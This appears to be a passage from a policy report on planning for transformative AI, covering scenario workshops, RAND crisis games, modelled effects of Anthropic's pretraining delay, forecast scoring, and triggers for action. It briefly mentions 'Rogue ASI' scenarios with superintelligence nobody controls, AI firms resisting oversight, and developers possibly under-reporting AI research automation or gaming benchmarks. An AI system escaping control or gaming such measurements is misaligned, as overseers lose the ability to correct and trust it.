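The design has some weaknesses. Each group of seven or eight people saw only one path, so some of the differences between the paths may reflect who was in each group. The slower path already included new restrictions on AI and strong job protection in many countries, so its "status quo" contained a good deal of government action. The second session asked for responses that participants thought "likely or important", so a reader can't tell whether a suggestion is a forecast or a recommendation.

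### RAND's crisis games

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) covers 26 tabletop games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 about economic and social disruption from AGI. A game usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia.

In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers much faster than retraining programmes or unemployment systems could respond. They also worried about the tax base and about AI companies becoming powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no easy answer to competition with China, since faster adoption could make the United States less stable and slower adoption could weaken its economic and political position.

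RAND recommends monitoring the job market in real time and approving emergency spending in advance, to begin once job displacement passes a set level. It also wants governments to test AI systems themselves instead of relying on the developers' reports. Before a crisis, it wants them to run trials of shorter working weeks, basic income and national service.

In a two-hour game, each player gets only 7 to 12 minutes to speak if everyone speaks equally. That is enough time to notice that nobody has the authority to send emergency payments, but not to design them. RAND's note-takers used a standard template, and an internal AI tool combined their notes before people checked the result. This makes the 26 games easier to compare, but a summary of common themes can easily omit a good objection that only one player raised.

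The number of games is also a misleading measure of the evidence. Another RAND report covers 26 games with five scenarios, held between June 2025 and February 2026, and a third covers 17 games that took place in Europe or had European scenarios. A scenario called Business and Civil Society appears in both sets of 26, and the dates of all three reports overlap. Some games were therefore probably counted more than once, in which case adding the figures to get 69 would overstate the total.

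### National security and relations between states

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes an earlier workshop that focused on security, held over a full day in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, organised it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part.

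The organisers varied how fast AI improves, how well people can control it and how many developers are near the frontier. They chose five scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as in 2025, but easier to control | Misuse | Encourage adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
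| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody controls | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent its development |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments must prepare for the whole range of scenarios and will probably need a great deal of international cooperation. The choice of scenarios makes this conclusion almost unavoidable, because three of the five contain superintelligence and no country could deal with those three alone. The organisers picked scenarios to bring out neglected risks, which is a sensible aim for a security workshop, but the set therefore does not show how urgent these risks are compared with others.

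The report's recommendations are more useful when they have opposing aims. For example, it suggests removing obstacles to adopting reliable AI, but also limiting the use of AI in areas such as nuclear launch decisions. A government can do both if it decides in advance which areas to exclude. The report recommends stronger cyber defences in response to the mildest scenario, but they would be valuable in all the others too.

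Security policies also depend on how other countries react, which a table can't capture. *Tsunami*, another RAND game, explores how national leaders might make decisions while AGI spreads through their societies and changes the balance of power between states. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) draws lessons about how governments might behave and how to design such games. These games can reveal a countermove that planners had missed, but they can't show how often real leaders would make it, because one different decision early on may change everything that follows.

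### A model applied to a real decision

Computer models can test a decision without any players. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

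When the AI Futures Project put the delay into its forecasting model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The project also modelled a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days, and Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's takeoff model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

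| Measure | What arrives later | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can take over AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
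| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can take over AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The six-week delay has so little effect because it stops only the training run. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods with their existing models and use what they find when training starts in January. The company loses only the extra help the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks.

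This loss can be small. Suppose that AI currently makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and that the new model would raise this to 2. The company then loses 0.3 days of unassisted research for each day it goes without the new model, or 12.6 days' worth over 42 days. If research later runs at five times the unassisted speed, the company makes up the loss in about two and a half days. If research never runs faster than twice the unassisted speed, making up the loss takes more than six days.

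The faster the takeoff people expect, therefore, the less they should expect Anthropic's delay to matter. Lifland and colleagues had concluded three weeks earlier that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. The result would also change if a dangerous ability came mainly from a larger training run rather than better methods, because postponing the run by six weeks could then postpone the ability by nearly as long.

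Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to every model. With a permanent 14-day wait, researchers always work with tools that are two weeks behind. Each late model also delays the next one a little, so the delay grows with every generation. Gould and Bostock add that even a 60-day wait falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said would greatly reduce the risk, since research continues with a model that is only slightly worse. Their estimates don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

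The two to three days also do not measure whether Anthropic's decision was right. Amodei said its main purpose was to improve the AI system's alignment and protect its weights, the files that contain the trained system, from theft. Six weeks may be enough for valuable security work even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay. The model does show that nobody should count on a single delay of this kind to give governments more time.

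### What these exercises can prove

When an experienced official says in a game that the unemployment system would collapse, that is good evidence of a weakness worth checking but poor evidence that the collapse will happen. The official is reacting to a crisis that somebody else invented, and real leaders would have better information, different advisers and much more to lose.

A game's findings can also just restate its designers' premises. According to RAND, each of its *Infinite Potential* games presents a future in which AGI advances faster than governance. Players who warn that AGI could outpace the government's tools are partly repeating that premise. Their more specific points, such as the need for spending that legislators approve in advance, are more useful to a planner because they don't follow directly from it.

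Agreement between exercises is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people and organisations took part in several of them. RAND and CIGI both sent participants to the IMF's exercise. Anton Korinek helped organise the IMF workshop and advised on the British scenarios. The Windfall Trust helped write the IMF's scenarios, and one of its staff advised the British team. The groups may be right about safety nets, but they did not reach their views independently.

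*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares ways of thinking about the future of AI and finds none that can reliably predict it. A survey records what experts believe but not why, and they could all be wrong for the same reason. In a workshop, participants can question each other's reasons. Avin considers workshops and role-plays perhaps the most promising methods, if they are realistic and use data. He is not a neutral judge, since his review led to the development of an AI role-playing game.

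Psychologists and management researchers have tested whether scenarios improve people's judgement, with mixed results. Paul Schoemaker's experiments in the early 1990s suggested that working through several scenarios can make people less overconfident, so that they give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. In 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported an experiment in which scenario planning made management students less sensitive to how a choice was worded. But Tetlock found that scenarios led experts to give probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Such studies measure judgement during or soon after an exercise, so they don't show whether a ministry makes better decisions two years later.

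An exercise can reveal weaknesses without leading a government to fix them. In Exercise Cygnus in October 2016, British officials rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic and found that the country was not ready. Many of the resulting recommendations were still unfinished when Covid arrived in 2020, and the official Covid inquiry later criticised the government for having prepared mainly for influenza. The same could easily happen with AI. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its scenarios widely and keep asking for them, which shows that officials like the scenarios but not that policies have improved.

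A government could test at little cost whether workshops change policy teams' plans. It could ask 20 teams to write down their plans and budgets, run the workshop with ten chosen at random, and compare the two groups' plans a year later. Twenty teams are too few to detect a small effect, but if the plans were indistinguishable, ministers would at least know that the workshops had not changed them much.

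### Choosing under several futures

A robust policy works acceptably in every scenario, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Planners can look for one by comparing regrets. A policy's regret in a scenario is the difference between its result and that of the best policy for that scenario. The table compares regrets for three versions of support for the unemployed, using invented losses in billions that include both public spending and hardship.

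| Policy | Loss if the transform scenario does not come | Loss if it comes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present insurance | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Prepare a benefit that can expand quickly | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Introduce a basic income now | 8 | 3 | 8 |

Preparing an expandable benefit has by far the smallest possible regret. It also has the lowest expected loss if the chance of the transform scenario is between about 8% and 88%, so ministers who strongly disagree about AI could still support it.

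This result depends on preparation being cheap. If the expandable benefit cost 3 billion to prepare instead of 0.5, its losses would rise to 3 and 6.5 billion, and it would beat the present insurance only if the transform scenario had a chance of more than about 46%. A government that prepares for several unlikely futures pays for all of them, though at most a few will happen. If the transform scenario does not happen, voters see the expense and may take the next warning less seriously. This is a good reason to prefer measures with other uses. A benefit that can expand quickly would also help in an ordinary recession or another pandemic, in which case part of the 0.5 billion would not be wasted.

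The same reasoning applies to slowing AI down. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slower progress could delay new medicines and other large benefits. They recommend that the United States prepare now in case it needs to slow AI research later, and that it choose measures that would do little harm if the risks prove exaggerated. Developing ways to check what AI companies are doing would sacrifice far less than an immediate halt. It would also let the government act later, but only if these methods are ready before the danger arrives.

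Mowshowitz rejects plans that would take too long if takeoff came in 2027, and plans that would fail if it came later. A ministry could apply this test to its expandable benefit by asking whether it could make the first payments by the end of 2027, and whether it could still afford to keep the system ready in 2035.

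## Checking the scenario against events

After writing a transform scenario and testing policies against it, a team still has to check whether events are moving towards that future. It needs measurements and an agreed way to tell when the scenario is wrong. Scenario writers and forecasters disagree about whether anyone can tell that a scenario is wrong if nobody has given it a probability.

### Whether to give a probability

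The Government Office for Science gave no likelihoods in its 2026 report. It argues that scenarios are for situations where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that more data or calculation can't remove this kind of uncertainty. The real future could also mix parts of its five scenarios or pass from one into another, so a percentage for Take-Off would mean little until someone decided how much of that scenario had to happen for it to count.

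Forecasters object that a scenario can never be wrong if nobody can score it. If Take-Off hasn't happened by 2031, its writers can say they never predicted it, but if it has, readers will credit them with foresight. A ministry that can't score its scenarios also can't learn which advisers to trust.

A rough probability hardly helps, since Korinek's figure of more than 10% for each scenario would fit any outcome. His suggestion that governments have expert teams regularly revise the probabilities was better. Even if the first figures are poor, a record of the revisions shows which scenarios the evidence increasingly supports.

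A forecast that gives a date for AGI without defining it is no easier to score. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". The writer Jason Lee points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?", 2026) that this prediction is hard to grade because it doesn't define AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), did define AGI first. By Lee's account, its definition requires AI to beat a professional in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work and cost at most five times as much as a person. The panel's median date was 2050.

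The omission is odd because the State of AI Report usually grades its own predictions carefully. A prediction with several conditions counts as a hit only if all of them come true. The report's predictions page lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made since 2018.

### Forecasting the steps

The better argument is for leaving whole scenarios without probabilities, as the Government Office for Science argues, while assigning probabilities to the steps within them, as the forecasters argue. For Take-Off, a team can give a probability to each event that would have to come first, as long as it states a date and a test for each.

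Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a record of who was right. They cite a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, where such records made it possible to identify people and methods that did much better than the rest.

A common way to score these forecasts is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Always saying 50% gives 0.25, so a team whose average stays above that would have done better by saying 50% every time. One result proves little, but a few dozen show whether a team's 80% forecasts come true about 80% of the time.

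The steps can also update a probability for the whole scenario, if a team wants one. Suppose it starts at 20%. It thinks AI is 90% likely to complete most month-long software projects by the end of 2027 if the transform scenario is on its way, and 40% likely otherwise. If AI does so, the probability rises to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 36%

If AI fails, the probability of the transform scenario falls to 4%. Success raises it only moderately, because AI could also complete such projects in less dramatic futures. If labour productivity then grows unusually fast in 2029, which the team considers 60% likely in the transform scenario and 5% likely otherwise, the probability rises from 36% to 87%. The most informative evidence comes from the last events in the sequence, when little time remains to prepare.

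AI can now forecast many steps of a scenario for little money. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals did better, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. A ministry could therefore get weekly forecasts on hundreds of questions.

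However, someone who does well on short-range questions, such as next year's test scores, may still be badly wrong about long-range ones, such as when AI will transform the economy. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

### How past forecasts fared

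Todd (2026) makes the broadest recent comparison of forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. It covers 18 months of forecasts, including his own for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months.

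Other groups predicted some of the same test results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were close to the results on most benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, on which AI scored 20 percentage points higher than expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo add that the respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on repairing real software.

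| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Compared with the forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 | Much faster | Todd |
| The same score | About 40% by the end of 2025 (survey) | 40.7% | On time | Epoch AI |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Much faster | Todd |
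| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 88% by the end of 2025 (survey) | 81% | Slower | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 | Faster | Todd |
| First major open mathematics problem solved by AI | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 | Much faster | Todd |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Faster | Todd |
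| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Slightly faster | Todd |
| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect by October 2026 | On time | Todd |

The last two rows matter most for a scenario of rapid transformation. Forecasters greatly underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve, but were about right on AI's economic effects. Although adoption exceeded expectations, AI was still used for less than 6% of work tasks. So the record supports an early date for the capability, but it does not yet support a short gap between capability and transformation.

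"Almost everyone underestimated it" also overstates how many separate mistakes people made. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that in many of his forecasts he assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who assumed this would inevitably forecast too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons together, so these misses are closer to one error than to five. A team that now assumes the fast trend for every measure could forecast too high just as widely if progress slows.

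Earlier forecasts have a mixed record. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and six years later a reviewer concluded in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* that they had been "just right". In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The best actual figure was $60 billion, according to the scorecard *How did Leopold do*.

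Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress before. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which professional superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores by the widest margin. Machine-learning researchers had corrected their forecasts by the second year, but the superforecasters had not. A planning team could give superforecasters less weight on benchmarks and still consider their views on the economy, where cautious forecasts have done well so far.

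People are also overconfident in both directions. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers to answer questions about AI in 2027 with ranges they were 90% certain would contain the right answer. On one question, about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right.

### *AI 2027* against 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most scenarios because it gives many numerical predictions with dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each quantity changed in reality and in the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario was published in April 2025. Its valuation reaches $500 billion by June in the scenario, but it did not reach that level until October in reality. The increase took about six months instead of two, so the valuation grew at roughly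 a third of the scenario's pace.

Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was far behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. The effect of AI on research speed was also far behind, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

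Their headline figure, 65% of the story's pace, depends on how they combined these measures. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, but averaging individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction gives 84%. The result for time horizons depends on which curve they use. Actual progress kept up with the path their model implied, but was only 66% as fast as the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. A team should therefore archive its exact forecasts and choose its scoring method before the results arrive.

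The gap between the scenario and real events narrowed during 2026. By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion. The scenario overstated the leading company's advantage. It put the company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but AI Futures Project now estimates a lead of at most two months.

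In August, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues then derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. They openly acknowledged that the result was unexpected and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion. Nobody could have noticed the failure if they had written only that rapid acceleration was "possible". The miss may be smaller than it looks, since METR's figures are rough.

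### What three years did to the British scenarios

The Government Office for Science has never assigned probabilities to its 2023 scenarios, but comparing them with the 2026 set shows which assumptions have become less plausible.

| Subject | Earlier position | Position described in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI systems | Chatbots that wait for requests | Agents that plan and carry out long tasks |
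| Capital spending by the largest technology firms | 2023 level | More than twice as high by 2025 |
| Weekly users of ChatGPT | About 200 million in mid-2024 | About 800 million in late 2025 |
| National leadership in AI | The United States, unchallenged | China leads in models that anyone can download |
| American policy | Safety first | Growth first, with little regulation |

The bottom of the capability scale, where AI mostly responds to requests, proved least accurate. By 2026, the office wrote that AI already worked with high autonomy and surpassed experts in some fields, which ruled out that extreme with four years left in the scenario period. Any plan that passed its test only in the low-capability scenarios needed retesting.

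The list of uncertainties lasted much better. The office mainly gave job losses their own axis and moved limits on computing power and data from ownership to capability, though it rewrote all the supporting evidence. But themes as broad as "capability" and "safety" would stay relevant in almost any future, so their survival is weak evidence that the 2023 work was good.

None of the 2023 scenarios scored high on global cooperation. Rivalry then grew, yet one of the 2026 scenarios, Augmented Growth, has the highest possible score. This is reasonable for a set meant to cover a wide range, but a reader who took the scores as evidence would think the prospects for cooperation had improved.

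The office was also slow to publish. It wrote the first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that ended America's uncontested lead. A team can avoid some of this delay by updating a short page of indicators every month and rewriting the stories only when the indicators require it.

### One indicator for each link

An indicator is a measured quantity that helps show which scenario is approaching, and a trigger is the level of that indicator at which a planned action starts. Korinek suggests watching benchmarks, investment, adoption and economic statistics. Benchmarks measure AI ability most directly, while economic statistics show whether that ability affects the economy, though usually much later.

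The next table gives one indicator for each step in a transform scenario. The thresholds are examples that a government would adjust to its own figures.

| Link | Indicator | Source | Delay | Trigger | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches AGI | Length of software project that AI completes half the time | Outside testers with unpublished tasks | 1–2 months | 80 hours | Review every plan that assumes AGI is decades away |
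| AI speeds up AI research | Pace of model improvement compared with 2023–2025 | Assessors with access to developers' data | 1–3 months | 3 times | Brief ministers monthly and prepare security measures |
| Science speeds up | New drug candidates entering human trials | Trial registries | 1–6 months | 50% above the five-year average | Pay for more trial sites and regulators |
| Firms adopt AI | Unemployment claims per 100 workers, together with output | Benefit records and national statistics | 1–3 months | More than 3 claims while output grows | Start the expandable benefit |
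| The state adopts AI | Waiting time for an appeal over benefits | Tribunal records | 1 month | 9 months instead of 6 | Appoint temporary tribunal members |

The fourth row combines claims and output because a rise in claims alone could result from an ordinary recession, when output falls. If claims rise while output grows, machines are more likely to be replacing people. The government might start the benefit in either case, but it would expect a recession to end.

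A trigger has to come early enough for the action to finish in time. If a quantity doubles every d months, and measuring it and then acting take L months together, the trigger should be

danger level × 2^(−L/d)

Suppose a government wants new security rules in place before AI can complete month-long projects, or 167 hours of work. Measurement takes two months and the rules take a year. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, the process has to start when AI can complete tasks of about 42 hours. If it doubles every four months, the threshold is about 15 hours, which METR's measurements had already passed in May 2026, so a government that believes the faster rate should have started by then.

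Low thresholds cause more false alarms, especially with noisy data. If each monthly reading has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Requiring two crossings in a row cuts this to about 3% if the errors are independent, but delays the response by a month. Repeating a flawed test would not help, since it would probably produce the same error twice.

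The threshold also has to stay fixed once the team has chosen it, because an official who can move it after seeing the data can always find a reason to wait. Forecasters, however, should change their estimates when the evidence changes. The AI Futures Project update explains that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

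### RAND's two triggers in December 2026

Sarma and colleagues recommend revising plans that assume a late AGI if AI systems complete multiweek software projects by themselves or have substantially automated more than 50% of AI research.

Whether the trigger for software projects has been met depends on how often AI has to succeed. The middle of Todd's estimate for late 2026 is a horizon of 35 hours. At that horizon, METR's formula (with β at 1) implies that AI would complete about 30% of two-week projects, which take about 80 working hours. So AI can probably finish some of them, which meets the loosest reading of the trigger, but it doesn't yet finish half. If the horizon doubles every four to five months, AI would reach half in the spring of 2027.

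Naam's evidence from real work, where AI agents reliably complete only tasks that take minutes, suggests a much later date. A ministry asking whether it could hand over a two-week project and rely on the result should treat this trigger as clearly not met.

The trigger for research automation is even more ambiguous, because "50% of AI research" could mean half the tasks, half the working hours or half the progress. If AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast and does its part of the work instantly, it has taken over work that used to take about 41% of the time. Staff estimates that they are 12 times as productive would imply 92% by the same method. But OpenAI's agents still failed to complete more than half of the research tasks lasting two to eight hours.

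These figures suggest that AI may already do more than half of the routine work at the leading companies, but people still direct the research. Lifland and colleagues extended Anthropic's chart of how much research it had automated, and the line did not reach full replacement of human researchers until late 2027. By December 2026, both of RAND's triggers had probably been met if read loosely, but neither had if read strictly.

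The loose reading is enough for RAND's purpose. Revising assumptions, the proposed response, takes a few weeks of staff time, so a government should do it now. The government would need the strict reading before taking an expensive or irreversible step.

Sarma and colleagues themselves warn against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams and many other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy barely changed. People argue about what a result means as soon as it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. This is a good argument against automatic bans, but a weaker one against automatic reviews or emergency payments, where the main danger is that officials argue until it is too late to act.

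### How testing goes wrong

Benchmarks stop being useful for tracking progress once AI models score near the maximum. In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which human experts score around 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% three years later, and the leading models' scores then became so close that the test could hardly distinguish between them. Sarma and colleagues recommended FrontierMath as a test that should remain useful for much longer, but AI reached 94% on it in September 2026, the year their review came out. A team that had chosen it as an indicator would now see almost no change in scores, however fast AI was improving.

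High scores can also come from training on the test questions. In one study, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. New or secret questions reduce this problem, and a team can depend less on any one test by following several that are likely to stop being useful at different times.

A few companies hold the best evidence on AI research. Sarma and colleagues want developers to record, in a standard form, how much of their research AI does, and perhaps to share those records through a trusted group. OpenAI now publishes success rates by task length and Google has followed, while Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. A government that relies on published data will therefore learn most about the companies that choose to be open, which may not be the ones moving fastest.

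People who measure AI often have ties to those who build it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking but released a quite different version to users. Forecasters have interests too. Benaich invests in AI companies, and the AI Futures Project campaigns for slower development and grades its own predictions. A ministry should pay somebody else to repeat the grading, although these ties don't make the results false.

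RAND's review has a different weakness. Language models drafted it and sometimes cited papers that did not exist. The human authors checked every reference before publication. They found no sign that the models' errors favoured one view, but acknowledge that different models may share blind spots. Using AI to judge forecasts about AI raises the same concern, and the new AI forecasters have no track record yet on questions about a takeoff.

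Finally, forecasts can change what they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became a target that the whole industry planned around. Gordon Moore called such a trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of AGI by 2027 may attract the money that makes it come true, or frighten governments into preventing AGI. Triggers can also change behavior. If a developer expects new rules once AI does half of its research, it has a reason to report a smaller share.

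This also makes it hard to score the most alarming forecasts. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows down by much. If companies or governments do slow down, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. A planning team can still test it by adding forecasts of things a slowdown would not affect, such as how well existing models perform on next year's tests.
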